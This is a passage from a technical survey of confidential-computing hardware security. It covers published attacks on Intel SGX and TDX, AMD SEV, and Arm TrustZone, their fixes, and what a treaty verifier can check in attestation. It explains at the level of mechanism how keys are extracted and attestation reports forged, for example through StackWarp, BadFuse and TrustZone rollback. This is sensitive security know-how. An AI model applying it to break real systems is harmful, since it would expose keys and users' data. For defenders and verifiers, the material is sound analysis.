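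LVI, like Spectre, needs a suitable sequence of instructions in the victim. Intel responded with compiler changes that restrict speculation and applied them to its own enclaves. Later chips included hardware fixes. One of the compiler changes helped attackers because it routed the end of every function through a single shared routine. SGAxe blocked access to that routine's page to stop the Quoting Enclave at the right moment.

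The compiler fix also complicated attestation, because Intel could not tell remotely whether a developer had applied it. For vulnerable machines, version 4 of Intel's attestation service therefore returned a warning that they might need hardened software, while version 3 returned "OK". The messaging service Signal treated the warning as a pass. A treaty verifier could do better by compiling the enclave itself with the fix and accepting only that build's hash.

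### ÆPIC Leak

ÆPIC Leak is an architectural flaw, meaning that it shows up in the ordinary results of instructions and does not involve transient execution. Borrello, Kogler and colleagues (*ÆPIC Leak*, 2022) found it by comparing known processor flaws with the standard categories of software bugs. They noticed that some transient flaws had no known architectural counterpart. One missing counterpart was a flaw in which the processor fails to initialize storage, so they searched for a case of it.

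Borrello and colleagues found a flaw in the APIC, the circuit that manages interrupts. Software accesses its registers through a block of memory addresses. Only 4 bytes of each 16-byte slot are defined, and Intel's documentation warns against reading the other 12. On the affected chips, reading them returned old data from the superqueue, a buffer between the second-level and last-level caches, so an attacker needed no timing measurements. The researchers compare the flaw to an uninitialized memory read inside the processor.

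The attack could read 48 bytes from every second 64-byte line of memory, or 37.5% of a page. It did so at about 335 bytes per second, with 92% of the data correct. To get data outside that portion, the researchers ran the enclave one instruction at a time and read its saved registers. These exposed 96 bits of a 128-bit AES key at one point in the program and the remaining 32 at another. Alternatively, a desktop processor could try every value of the missing 32 bits in under 11 seconds. The attack recovered 94 of 100 test keys, in 1.35 seconds on average, and also extracted the attestation key from Intel's official Quoting Enclave.

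Only an administrator can read the APIC's addresses, and major hypervisors do not expose the real addresses to their guests. Ordinary cloud customers were therefore safe, but SGX is supposed to withstand a hostile administrator. The flaw affected Ice Lake processors, including those in third-generation Xeon servers, and Alder Lake processors. *SGX.Fail* extended the attack to Rocket Lake and used it to break the privacy of the Secret Network, a blockchain.

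Intel issued a microcode update and did a TCB recovery. The researchers found that switching the APIC to the newer x2APIC mode, which removes the block of addresses, also stopped the leak completely.

### Downfall

Downfall exploits an instruction called gather, which collects values scattered across memory into one wide register. To do this quickly, the processor uses an internal buffer that a core's two threads share, and gather could transiently pass on old data from it. Many other operations use the same buffer, including copying memory and saving registers.

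*Downfall* (Moghimi, 2023) describes a flaw in Intel Core processors from the sixth generation (Skylake) to the eleventh (Tiger Lake). The attack also worked on Ice Lake servers, whose hardware Intel had fixed against the earlier leaks. Intel's updates overwrote other buffers when the processor left an enclave, but this did not help because they did not clear the buffer that the attack used.

Moghimi tested the attack on SGX using a Kaby Lake laptop chip with the latest microcode and hyperthreading off. He paused an enclave just after it had loaded its sealing key into a register, then made it retry the next instruction repeatedly. Each attempt saved and restored the registers, which put the key in the leaky buffer again. He collected the key in four pieces, spending ten seconds on each, and repeated the attack when unrelated data interfered.

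Intel's microcode update stops the gather instruction from passing on transient results. Intel said the update could slow some workloads by up to 50%. It also said the newer Alder Lake, Raptor Lake and Sapphire Rapids chips are unaffected, which Moghimi attributes to a general redesign rather than a security decision.

### How much each fix closed

The table lists the main attacks. The affected generations come from *SGX.Fail* and the researchers who found each flaw.

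| Attack | Where the data leaked | Obtained from SGX | Generations affected | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | L1 data cache | Attestation key | Skylake to Coffee Lake | Clear the cache; new silicon |
| MDS (2019) | Fill and store buffers | Data in use | Skylake to Coffee Lake; some variants to Whiskey Lake | Overwrite the buffers; new silicon |
| CacheOut and SGAxe (2020) | Fill buffers, after eviction from L1 | Attestation key | Skylake to Whiskey Lake | Microcode update; new silicon |
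| LVI (2020) | Same buffers as MDS, in reverse | Enclave memory | Nearly all Intel chips available in 2020 | Compiler changes; new silicon |
| ÆPIC Leak (2022) | Superqueue | Attestation key | Ice Lake, Rocket Lake, Alder Lake | Microcode update |
| Downfall (2023) | Vector register buffer | Sealing key | Skylake to Tiger Lake | Block gather's transient results |

Changes in silicon made Ice Lake and Rocket Lake immune to Foreshadow, MDS, CacheOut and CrossTalk. But Ice Lake kept the gather flaw and introduced the APIC flaw, so users who upgraded to escape the published attacks were exposed to a new one that nobody had found yet.

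The microcode fixes were narrower. Overwriting buffers protects only those on Intel's list, and Downfall leaked data from one that wasn't on it. The protection also ends once an attacker moves the data back into a buffer, as CacheOut did. Blocking the transient results of the gather instruction is closer to a real fix, but it applies only to that instruction.

Automated testing has had a similar limit. Transynther, a tool that searches processors for Meltdown-type leaks, missed Downfall because it never generated a gather instruction. When Moghimi modified it to test only gather, it found the flaw within 1,000 tests. By then the vulnerable chips had been on sale for about nine years. A verifier can refuse hardware with known flaws, but a clean record is weak evidence that a chip has no undiscovered flaws of this kind.

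### Newer processors and TDX

Borrello and colleagues warned that ÆPIC Leak might also compromise TDX, because TDX relies on SGX for its attestations. Transient execution can also cause leaks in the TDX Module itself.

In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) examined version 1.5 of the TDX module for Google, with Intel's help. They found five vulnerabilities, three of which were speculative out-of-bounds reads. In flaws of this type, the software checks that a number is within range, but the processor reads past the end of a table before the check finishes. The three flaws could expose the module's confidential memory to a malicious hypervisor or virtual machine, and each scored 4.1 out of 10 for severity. A fourth flaw, an arithmetic error, exposed up to 8 kilobytes of the module's memory without speculation.

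The worst flaw, scored at 7.9, was in how TDX 1.5 moves a confidential virtual machine from one server to another, and did not depend on a hardware leak. The receiving hypervisor could interrupt the transfer partway through, start a different setup procedure that marked the virtual machine as open to debugging, and deliberately make that procedure fail. The TDX module reported the failure but kept the debug setting, and the transfer resumed without a new check. The hypervisor could then read all of the virtual machine's memory, even though the customer had verified its attestation before the move.

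Intel fixed all five flaws in later versions of the module and planned a TCB recovery after their disclosure in February 2026. Google found no sign that anyone had used the flaws against its customers. The migration feature and another new feature had added 34,862 lines of code to the module. The review did not cover the Quoting Enclave, attacks based on memory access patterns, or a closed-source component that checks the machine's configuration.

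*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) cites two other attacks on TDX, a timing attack called T-Time and a remote power attack called "OOPS!" that also targets SGX.

A treaty verifier can easily avoid the migration flaw, because the attestation report shows whether a virtual machine can migrate and the verifier can reject any that can. The verifier then also doesn't have to trust the server at the other end of a migration, which the prover would control too.

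## AMD's encrypted virtual machines: three generations and their breaks

Researchers have broken all three generations of AMD's confidential virtual machines, often by controlling only the hypervisor. A few attacks also require replacing the boot firmware, which a state can do in its own data center.

### SEV and SEV-ES

The original SEV let the hypervisor read or change a virtual machine's registers. SEV-ES prevented this by encrypting them. Neither generation stopped the hypervisor from choosing which encrypted page a virtual machine received when it read from memory.

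SEVered (2018) exploited the hypervisor's control over which physical page lies behind each address that a virtual machine uses. If a web server in the virtual machine is about to send a public file, the hypervisor can redirect the file's address to the page that holds a private key. That page has not moved in physical memory, so the processor decrypts it correctly and the server sends out the key. According to *Lost in the Pages* (2025), remapping attacks on SEV-ES could also make the victim run unwanted code.

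Attestation failed for a different reason. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) traces the failure to the signing key. Each chip signed its reports with one fixed key, and the firmware version was only a field in the report. An attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, use the flaw to run code on AMD's security processor, and copy the key. The attacker could then sign reports listing any firmware version. Buhren, Werling and Seifert described this attack in *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019). A firmware update could not repair a chip whose key had leaked, because the key never changed.

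### What SEV-SNP added

SEV-SNP addressed both problems. It first appeared in the third generation of AMD's EPYC server processors, code-named Milan.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, explains how SEV-SNP's page-ownership table stops remapping. For each physical page, the table records which virtual machine owns it, the address at which that machine should see it, and whether the machine has accepted it. The hypervisor can assign a page, but only the virtual machine can accept it. If the hypervisor changes the assignment, the hardware clears the acceptance mark.

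In the web server example, the hypervisor points the file's address at the page holding the key. The processor blocks the access because that page belongs at another address. If the hypervisor first rewrites the page's entry to give the file's address, the acceptance mark is cleared and the access causes an exception. The virtual machine had already accepted a page at that address, so it can detect the swap and should shut down. If its software accepts the new page instead, the protection is lost.

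For attestation, AMD replaced the fixed key with one that depends on the firmware version. Each chip has a secret root seed, T₂₅₅, from which it computes a chain of values

Tᵢ₋₁ = H(Tᵢ),

where H is a one-way hash function. Firmware with version number v receives a value derived from T at position v. Someone who breaks version 3 can compute the values for versions 2 and 1 by hashing again, but would have to reverse the hash to reach version 4. A verifier who insists on version 4 can therefore reject the stolen key.

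*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz et al., 2026) states that SEV-SNP stopped most of the earlier attacks that read or modified a virtual machine's memory. Later attacks had to use other methods.

### Secrets in the ciphertext

Under SEV-SNP, the hypervisor could at first read encrypted memory and watch for ciphertexts that changed or repeated. CipherLeaks (2021) used this to break constant-time cryptography.

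Constant-time code does not help. For example, a program might keep two numbers in memory and swap them if a secret bit is 1, or write both back unchanged if it is 0. It runs the same instructions and touches the same addresses in both cases, as constant-time code should. But if the two numbers differ, their ciphertexts change only when the bit is 1, so the hypervisor can learn the bit by comparing the ciphertexts before and after.

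Heracles (2025) went further with a chosen-plaintext attack, in which the attacker gets the hardware to encrypt data the attacker chooses. If the attacker knows 15 bytes of a 16-byte block, the last byte has only 256 possible values. The right guess produces the same ciphertext as the secret when the hardware encrypts both at the same address. Such comparisons are possible because the hypervisor can move a virtual machine's pages to different addresses, even though it can't read them.

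AMD's main defense against ciphertext leaks is Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the memory controller from showing a page's ciphertext to anyone except the page's owner. AMD also added a launch setting that forbids page relocation, after attacks exploited it. A virtual machine can require both protections, and Asad and colleagues note that a verifier can check them in the attestation report. The leak remains on older processors that don't support Ciphertext Hiding and wherever the host leaves it off. In those cases, software can still defend itself by randomizing every write. Ciphertext Hiding does not stop someone who reads the ciphertext directly from the memory bus, as the TEE.fail attack did.

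Processors also have performance counters, which record how often internal events occur. Gast and colleagues found in CounterSEVeillance that SEV-SNP left as many as 228 of these counters visible to the hypervisor, which could use them to infer what a virtual machine was doing. According to Shen and Qin, attackers can extract cryptographic secrets this way, and AMD has introduced counter virtualization in recent designs to prevent it.

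### Interrupts and other input from the host

A virtual machine needs the hypervisor's help with some instructions, such as those that communicate with devices. Because SEV-ES encrypts the registers, the hypervisor can no longer read the details of the request from them. AMD therefore added an exception, called #VC, that the processor raises when the virtual machine reaches such an instruction. A handler inside the virtual machine copies only the necessary values to a shared page, waits for the hypervisor's reply, and copies the reply back.

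*WESEE* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) showed that the hypervisor could trigger this exception itself, at any time, and give a false reason for it. Suppose a program has just loaded a secret key into a register to compare it with a key that a user typed. The hypervisor injects a #VC and claims that the program has requested a service that uses that register. The handler copies the secret to the shared page. It then copies the hypervisor's reply into the register, so the hypervisor can also replace the secret with the typed key and make the comparison succeed.

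The Linux handler dealt with 19 kinds of event, 10 of which copied registers or memory. Three were enough to read and write any of the virtual machine's memory. The researchers stole encryption keys from a web server, switched off a firewall and opened a shell with full administrator rights. They timed the attack by following page faults and did not need to single-step the virtual machine.

Heckler, from the same year, used ordinary interrupts. One is an old way to make system calls on x86 processors, and injecting it changes register values inside the virtual machine. Both attacks resemble SIGY, which made SGX enclaves run their error handlers at the wrong time. Zhang and colleagues describe Heckler and WeSee as mitigated. SEV-SNP also has a restricted mode in which the hypervisor can only notify the virtual machine that an event is waiting, and current processors can filter injected interrupts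 in hardware.

The host can also supply harmful input before the operating system starts. ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system, can contain small programs. Takekoshi and colleagues used them in 2025 to insert code into the kernel of a confidential virtual machine. This works because the launch measurement does not cover the tables, as Shen and Qin explain. A treaty verifier would see the expected measurement even though the prover had altered the running system. To prevent this, the software's developers would have to restrict what ACPI programs can do or check the tables.

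### CacheWarp and StackWarp

CacheWarp (2023) made virtual machines read outdated data, which SEV-SNP is supposed to prevent. Processors hold new data in a cache for a while before writing it to memory, and the x86 instruction INVD empties the cache without saving its contents. The hypervisor interrupted the virtual machine after a write and used INVD to discard the new value. When the virtual machine resumed, it read the old value from memory. The attack did not change the page-ownership table, and checks against the table still passed because the page had the right owner and address.

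CacheWarp worked against all three generations of SEV. AMD issued microcode updates for Zen 3, the core design in Milan, and Zen 4 does not have the flaw.

StackWarp, made public in January 2026, changes a program's stack pointer. The stack is the memory where a program keeps temporary values and the addresses to which its functions return, and the stack pointer marks the current position in it. A circuit in AMD processors called the stack engine tracks changes to the pointer to speed up common operations. An undocumented configuration bit turns the stack engine on or off for the whole core, which two threads may be sharing.

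The hypervisor runs on one thread and the virtual machine on the other. If the hypervisor switches the engine off while the virtual machine is adding data to its stack, the processor stores the data but does not update the stack pointer. When the hypervisor switches the engine back on, the processor applies the missing change all at once. The attacker can choose the direction of the shift and its size, up to 640 bytes at a time. The program then reads the wrong value or returns to the wrong place.

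Zhang and colleagues used this to log in through OpenSSH, a remote-access program, without a valid password. They also gained administrator rights through the `sudo` command in 16 of 20 attempts, each within 8 seconds, and took control of the kernel in all 10 attempts.

Their fourth attack extracted a 2,048-bit RSA key from a single faulty signature. RSA's public modulus is n = p·q, and anyone who learns the prime p or q can compute the private key. To save time, many programs compute a signature separately modulo p and modulo q and then combine the halves. If one half is wrong, the faulty signature s reveals a prime:

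gcd(sᵉ − m, n),

where e is the public exponent, m the padded message and gcd the greatest common divisor. With n = 5 × 11 = 55, e = 3 and m = 2, the correct signature is 18, because 18³ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. Suppose an error in the half for 11 produces 8 instead. Then 8³ − 2 = 510, and the greatest common divisor of 510 and 55 is 5, one of the secret primes. Constant-time code gives no protection, since the attack makes the program compute something wrong and does not depend on watching its memory accesses.

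The researchers informed AMD in March 2025, and AMD released microcode updates in July. Its bulletin, AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, scores the flaw at 3.2 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale and 4.6 on a later one. That seems low for an attack that took over the kernel. The need for administrator privileges lowers the scores, but SEV-SNP is meant to resist attackers who have those privileges. The bulletin also scores the loss of confidentiality as none, although the researchers stole a private key.

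Zhang and colleagues found the underlying bug in every Zen generation they tested, from Zen 1 to Zen 5, and list a second-generation EPYC chip as exploitable, but AMD lists the first two EPYC generations as unaffected. AMD's bulletin concerns SEV-SNP, which those processors do not support, so the researchers probably counted older forms of SEV and AMD did not.

Turning off hyperthreading stops StackWarp, and the attestation report shows whether it is off. AMD has also published microcode version numbers that a verifier can require. The researchers found no equivalent flaw when they ran their search on an Intel TDX processor.

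### Forged microcode

Microcode is firmware inside the processor that controls how some instructions work. AMD signs its microcode updates so that processors will accept only genuine ones. As in most signature schemes, the signature is computed on a short hash of the update, so it is secure only if nobody can make a different update with the same hash.

EntrySign, disclosed in February 2025, broke AMD's signature check on microcode. The blog Unmitigated Risk reports that Google found the check used an insecure hash. An attacker with administrator access to the host could exploit this to load microcode that AMD had never approved. This is more serious than a flaw in one instruction, because the attacker can redefine instructions that the virtual machine's protection depends on.

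According to Shen and Qin, AMD responded to this and other microcode flaws with updates that raised the version numbers in attestation. Verifiers can then refuse machines that still report an older version.

### Attacks on the page-ownership table

The page-ownership table sits in ordinary memory. Once set up, it protects itself along with everything else, but something else has to protect it during setup. RMPocalypse (2025) exploited a gap in coordination between the main processor cores and the security processor during setup. This let the hypervisor control the table's initial contents and so compromise the virtual machines that later depended on it.

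*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) attacked the same table through the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. At startup, the boot firmware tells this network which addresses belong to devices. AMD does not trust that firmware and locks the routes to memory against it, but the researchers found that device routes take priority over these. Malicious firmware could therefore declare that a device occupied part of the memory's address range and divert the security processor's writes to that device.

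Those writes included the ones that set up the page-ownership table. Because they never arrived, the table still contained zeros and did not stop the hypervisor from accessing confidential virtual machines. The attacker could read and write the machines' memory, switch a running machine into debug mode, and forge attestation reports. SEV-SNP detected none of this. The attack requires control of the hypervisor and boot firmware, which a treaty prover would have, but no physical access.

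The researchers reported the flaw in August 2025. They also wanted to test Intel's equivalent checks but gave up because those are proprietary and undocumented. The lack of a similar attack on TDX is therefore weak evidence that none is possible.

### Milan's root seed

The versioned attestation key is secure only as long as the root seed stays secret. Shen and Qin extracted the seed from Milan processors in 2026, using software alone.

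Their first attack, MilanLaunchy, runs unauthorized code on the security processor. AMD had signed Milan's firmware while it was encrypted, so decrypting the same signed data with a different key produced different code, and the signature check still passed. The first Zen processors did not have this flaw because their signature covered the decrypted firmware. Zen 4 and Zen 5 check the firmware in both forms. AMD had mentioned the flaw in a 2021 bulletin without technical details and had issued a fix.

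An attacker can always undo that fix by reinstalling the old firmware, because Milan's built-in startup code is permanent and does not prevent downgrades. But the old firmware receives only the versioned key's value for its own low version number, so an attacker using MilanLaunchy alone cannot produce a report that shows current firmware.

The second attack, BadFuse, removes this limit. The chip stores its root seed in fuses, which software can change from 0 to 1 but never back. AMD blocked software from reading these fuses but not from writing to them. An attacker can try to set one bit and restart the machine. If the attestation key changes, the bit was 0; if not, it was already 1. Repeating this for all 256 bits reveals the original seed. Alternatively, the attacker can write their own public key into other fuses. The chip then accepts firmware that the attacker has signed and labeled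 with the highest version number, and it gives that firmware the root seed.

With the seed, an attacker can sign reports for any firmware version, including ones AMD has not released. AMD replied that an internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because BadFuse first requires MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed. This argument is weak because the earlier fix left the old firmware exploitable and relied on the root seed staying secret, and BadFuse reveals it.

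### The attacks compared

In every attack in the table, the attacker controls the hypervisor. The second column lists anything else the attacker needs. For the general flaws, the last column gives the SEV generation instead of individual processor models.

| Attack | Further access needed | Result | AMD's response | Affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEVered (2018) | None | Virtual machine reveals its own data | Page-ownership table in SEV-SNP | SEV, SEV-ES |
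| *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) | Install old firmware | Attestation key stolen | Versioned key in SEV-SNP | SEV, SEV-ES |
| CipherLeaks (2021) | None | Secrets leak from constant-time code | Ciphertext Hiding | Processors without Ciphertext Hiding, or with it off |
| CacheWarp (2023) | None | Virtual machine uses old data | Microcode for Zen 3; fixed in Zen 4 | All three generations of SEV |
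| Heckler (2024) | None | Register values and program flow changed | Mitigated | SEV-SNP; also Intel TDX |
| WeSee (2024) | None | Memory read and written | Mitigated | SEV-SNP |
| CounterSEVeillance (2025) | None | Cryptographic secrets leak | Counter virtualization | SEV-SNP without counter virtualization |
| EntrySign (2025) | Load microcode | Forged microcode runs | Updates with higher version numbers | SEV-SNP |
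| Heracles (2025) | Known data in the virtual machine | Secrets recovered by comparing ciphertexts | Ban on page relocation; Ciphertext Hiding | SEV-SNP without these protections |
| RMPocalypse (2025) | None | Page-ownership table corrupted | Firmware update | SEV-SNP |
| StackWarp (2026) | Hyperthreading on | Keys stolen, kernel taken over | Microcode, July 2025 | EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 |
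| Fabricked (2026) | Replace boot firmware | Memory access, forged attestation | Assigned CVE-2025-54510 | EPYC with SEV-SNP |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | Rewrite firmware storage | Root seed stolen, any report forged | No action on BadFuse | EPYC Milan |

### Did the new generations help?

Each generation closed security holes. SEV-ES ended direct access to registers, and the page-ownership table ended simple remapping. The versioned key limited the damage from MilanLaunchy for years after AMD's 2021 fix. Under the original SEV, the hypervisor could read a confidential virtual machine's memory by redirecting an address. To do this now, an attacker needs a specific flaw in the processor or its software.

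New features also brought new flaws. WeSee depends on the exception that AMD added when it encrypted the registers, while RMPocalypse and Fabricked target the page-ownership table. But these flaws do not make SEV-SNP worse than its predecessors. Corrupting the table restores powers over memory that the hypervisor always had under SEV-ES, and AMD's fix removes them again.

But added complexity explains only some of the record. CacheWarp, StackWarp, Heckler, CounterSEVeillance and EntrySign exploit features that ordinary processors also have, such as caches, interrupts and microcode updates. On an ordinary server, the administrator is allowed to use or configure these features, and doing so harms nobody. Zhang and colleagues point out that StackWarp is a security problem only when a virtual machine needs protection from the administrator. AMD added that protection to processors designed to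 give the host control, so every privileged function needed checking again. Zhang and colleagues found StackWarp by systematically flipping configuration bits, including undocumented ones, so there may be more flaws of this kind.

For a treaty verifier, forged attestation matters more than stolen data, and AMD's protection against forgery has improved less. Forging a report took one firmware flaw on the early chips and a chain of two on Milan, with the same result. A verifier can require current microcode, Ciphertext Hiding and a ban on page relocation. It should also require signatures from the chip's own key, because the alternative key that AMD offers cloud providers does not identify the chip. All these checks rely on the attestation report, so they fail once the prover can forge one. No firmware requirement can solve this on Milan, so a verifier would have to exclude those processors.

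## Arm TrustZone: software and update flaws in phones

A verifier can reject AMD's Milan processors by model, but TrustZone devices are harder to judge because Arm supplies only a hardware partition and other companies write the software it protects. Most known successful attacks exploited bugs in that software, or old versions that phones still accepted.

The partition depends on one bit, which records whether a processor core is in the normal world or the secure world. The chip's internal bus carries the bit to memory and devices, so the hardware can block normal-world requests for secure-world resources. The secure world has its own small operating system, which runs programs called trusted applications. These check fingerprints, store keys or decrypt copy-protected films. Android sends them requests through a monitor, the software that switches between worlds.

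Several of these secure operating systems are in wide use. Qualcomm's is QSEE. Samsung used Trustonic's Kinibi on phones with its own Exynos chips before writing a replacement called TEEGRIS. Phones with MediaTek chips may run Kinibi, TEEGRIS or BeanPod.

### Bugs in the secure world

In *Understanding the Prevailing Security Vulnerabilities in TrustZone-assisted TEE Systems*, Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues (2020) collected 207 bug reports from 2013 to mid-2018, mainly about systems from Qualcomm, Trustonic, Huawei and Nvidia, and Linaro's open-source system. Of the 124 flaws with a CVE identifier, 53 (43%) were critical, meaning they scored at least 9 out of 10, compared with 15% for Linux over the same period. Qualcomm accounted for 92 of the 124, but the researchers warn against ranking vendors by these counts because Qualcomm may report its bugs more diligently.

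They sorted the 187 reports that involved programming errors as follows.

| Kind of bug | Where or what | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked input or output | Trusted applications | 62 |
| | Kernel of the secure operating system | 52 |
| | Boot loader | 5 |
| | Monitor | 2 |
| Code that does not do what its designers intended | Memory protection | 32 |
| | Security mechanisms, such as cryptography | 11 |
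| | Device configuration | 8 |
| Outside influences | Programs interfering with each other | 11 |
| | Software side channels | 4 |

Nearly two-thirds of the flaws were failures to check input or output, such as copying data into a space too small for it. Programmers have known about such errors for decades, and ordinary operating systems have defenses that make them harder to exploit. One defense is to load each program at an unpredictable address, so that an attacker cannot tell where its code is. Kinibi loaded every trusted application at the same address. QSEE varied the address, but only among roughly 512 possibilities (about 9 bits of randomness).

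The secure world also contained more code than its purpose suggests. On a Galaxy S7, Kinibi and its monitor took up 350 kilobytes, but the trusted applications added 5 megabytes. Widevine, Google's program for playing protected video, accepted 70 different commands on Qualcomm phones. QSEE let any trusted application access any of Android's memory, so a bug in Widevine could give an attacker control of the whole phone.

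### Qualcomm's disk-encryption keys

Android's full-disk encryption encrypted the phone's storage with a random key and protected that key with the user's password. Short passwords are easy to guess, so the phone also mixed in a secret of its own. Someone who copied the encrypted storage would have to make every guess on the phone, which can limit how quickly guesses are made.

On iPhones, that secret is a 256-bit key in the chip's fuses. As the blog Bits Please explains in *Extracting Qualcomm's KeyMaster Keys* (2016), software can tell the encryption circuit to use the key but cannot read it. Qualcomm's design gave the equivalent key to KeyMaster, a trusted application, so any attacker who took over the secure world could read it.

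Gal Beniamini, the security researcher who found this weakness, exploited two bugs. The first let him run code inside the Widevine application. The second gave him control of QSEE's kernel, which did not check the memory addresses that trusted applications passed to it. An attacker who has KeyMaster's key can guess the user's password on other computers, and CIO's *Android full disk encryption can be brute-forced on Qualcomm-based devices* concludes that the encryption is then only as strong as that password. At a thousand guesses per second, trying every four-digit PIN would take ten seconds.

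Wccftech's *Android Encryption is Much Weaker Than iOS* quotes Beniamini as also concluding that Qualcomm and the phone makers could break the encryption themselves if law enforcement asked. Apple's design limits what even the manufacturer can extract.

Attacks on Qualcomm's secure world have also succeeded without a bug of this kind. NCC Group's *Hardware-Backed Heist* describes extracting ECDSA signing keys by observing hardware that both worlds share. The CLKSCREW attack worked by disturbing the processor's clock and voltage from software.

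### Samsung's key storage

Samsung's key-storage application had a cryptographic design error. It encrypted each key and gave the result to Android to store. Android could not decrypt the encrypted keys because the encryption key stayed in the secure world.

The application used AES in GCM mode, which turns the encryption key and a number called an initialization vector (IV) into a stream of bits S. The ciphertext is C = P ⊕ S, where P is the data. An IV must never be reused with the same key, because it would produce the same S. In *Trust Dies in Darkness*, Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool (2022) found that Samsung let the normal world choose the IV.

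An attacker who controls Android can therefore have the application encrypt a known key P₁ with the IV that once protected a secret key P₂. The two ciphertexts reveal the secret:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ ⊕ P₁ = P₂.

With four-bit keys, suppose S is 0110, the known key is 1010 and the secret key is 0011. The ciphertexts are 1100 and 0101. Combining them gives 1001, and combining that with the known key gives 0011, the secret key. The attacker never learns the encryption key, and the secure world runs Samsung's code as written.

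About 100 million Samsung phones were vulnerable to these attacks. Newer models used a safer format, but the researchers could make them fall back to the old one. They also used the flaw to get past a FIDO2 web login, in which a website trusts a signature because the key is supposed to be locked inside the phone. Remote attestation relies on the same assumption. Shakevsky and colleagues blame proprietary design and call for open, proven standards, which would have let outside cryptographers catch such a basic error much earlier.

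### Old software with a valid signature

Trusted applications are usually kept in the phone's ordinary storage, and the secure world checks the vendor's signature before loading one. Fixing a bug does not invalidate the signature on the old version, so an attacker who keeps a copy can load it again and exploit the bug. This is called a rollback attack.

The defense is a version number inside the signed file and a minimum version that the phone stores where Android cannot change it. Suppose the flawed application's version and the phone's minimum are both 0. If the vendor ships the repaired application as version 1, the phone raises its minimum to 1 and refuses the flawed one. If the vendor labels the repaired application 0 as well, the phone accepts both.

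Vendors generally left the version numbers unchanged. Beniamini (2017), writing for Google's Project Zero, checked more than 45 firmware images for Qualcomm phones from makers including Google, Samsung, LG and Motorola. In all but one image, every trusted application was still version 0. The Nexus 6 had received a repaired Widevine application, but the phone would still load the flawed one.

There were practical reasons for this. Some phones stored the minimum version in fuses, and writing to fuses can damage a phone already in use. Google let owners of its phones install any firmware version, but old versions would stop working if the phone rejected the applications they contained. Some makers also gave many applications the same identifier, so they could not block one without affecting the others.

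### How many phones still load vulnerable applications

Seven years later, Busch, Mao and Payer, in *Spill the TeA* (2024), measured the problem across 51 phone models from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Transsion, which together had more than 65% of the Android market. They extracted 35,541 copies of trusted applications from 1,330 firmware images and checked them for 37 publicly known vulnerabilities. Of the 51 models, 29 could still load at least one trusted application with a known vulnerability, even with the newest firmware. The breakdown below totals their results by secure operating system.

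| Secure operating system | Models studied | Models with a loadable vulnerable application |
|---|---|---|
| Kinibi | 15 | 15 |
| TEEGRIS | 10 | 6 |
| BeanPod | 8 | 4 |
| QSEE | 18 | 4 |

The low figures for BeanPod and QSEE are misleading. BeanPod's file format has no version counter, and its four apparently safe models are Transsion phones for which the researchers knew of no vulnerable application. They also knew of none for any of the 12 QSEE phones from makers other than Samsung. These phones would probably fail too if someone published a bug.

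Only Samsung had raised any version counters. When an increase blocked a vulnerable application, it came an average of 99 days after the public advisory. The average delay was 245 days on Exynos phones with TEEGRIS and zero on Samsung's older Kinibi phones. Samsung began raising the counters routinely with the Galaxy S21 and S22.

Busch and colleagues checked some of these results on real phones. Keysight's *Breaking TEE Security Part 1* (2021) reported that Samsung fixed a set of TEEGRIS flaws on the Galaxy S10 at the end of 2019. On an S10 with firmware from January 2023, Busch and colleagues loaded old versions of seven vulnerable applications, crashed six and took control of one. On a Xiaomi Redmi 9A, they loaded a vulnerable application from another phone's firmware, one that Xiaomi had never shipped on that model.

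Samsung told the researchers that it applied rollback prevention to models released after the S22, and that older phones could not receive it because the update would be too large. Samsung assigned no CVE. Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and MediaTek had not replied when the paper appeared.

*Not To Be Trusted*, a talk by 0ddc0de, gannimo and Philipp at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2025, demonstrated such an attack on a fully updated Xiaomi Redmi Note 11. Starting with control of Android, they loaded an old version of an application that treated numbers from the attacker as memory addresses, a bug that Xiaomi's current firmware had already fixed. They then used a flaw in BeanPod to reach the processor's highest privilege level, where the monitor runs.

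TrustZone has no hardware mechanism for reporting to an outsider which software is running, so vendors must implement attestation in the secure world's own software, as Cerdeira and colleagues note. An attacker who controls that software can make the phone send false reports about what it is running.

In the Pixel 6 and later models, Google instead includes trusted applications in the signed firmware, and the secure world does not load others while the phone is running. This prevents the attack that Busch and colleagues measured, but it also removes the flexibility to add applications from other companies.

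### One chip design, many patch records

A verifier learns very little from knowing that a device uses TrustZone. A phone's security depends on its chip, its secure operating system, the applications from the chipmaker, the phone maker and third parties, and which version limits, if any, were set. Phones from the same brand can differ in these respects. Samsung's phones in the study used three secure operating systems, and in 2020 Samsung blocked a flawed Widevine application on the cheap Galaxy A10 but left it loadable on the S10, A40 and S20.

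Partial patching can help attackers. A raised counter on the A10 suggests that the old application had a serious flaw, and the other three phones used the same code. The problem may extend across companies, since Busch and colleagues found 14 MediaTek applications that Oppo, Vivo and Xiaomi share. Some of those phones run Kinibi, which supports version counters, and others run BeanPod, which does not. Blocking one of these applications on Kinibi would point attackers to a flaw that BeanPod phones could not block. The researchers expected this but had not yet seen a clear case.

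Intel's patches can also be slow to reach machines, but every Intel quote includes its TCB version in a standard form. Trusted applications have no equivalent public record. Busch and colleagues had to reverse-engineer several file formats to read the version counters, and they suggest that vendors announce each counter increase in their security bulletins.

A treaty party might still use TrustZone, for example in a tamper-evident monitoring device with an Arm chip. It would do best to write or inspect all the secure-world software itself, keep that software small, build the applications into the signed firmware and enforce version limits from the first release. It would also need to control the signing keys. On commercial phones the vendor holds these keys, and even an owner with full control of Android cannot run their own code in the secure world.

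### Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture

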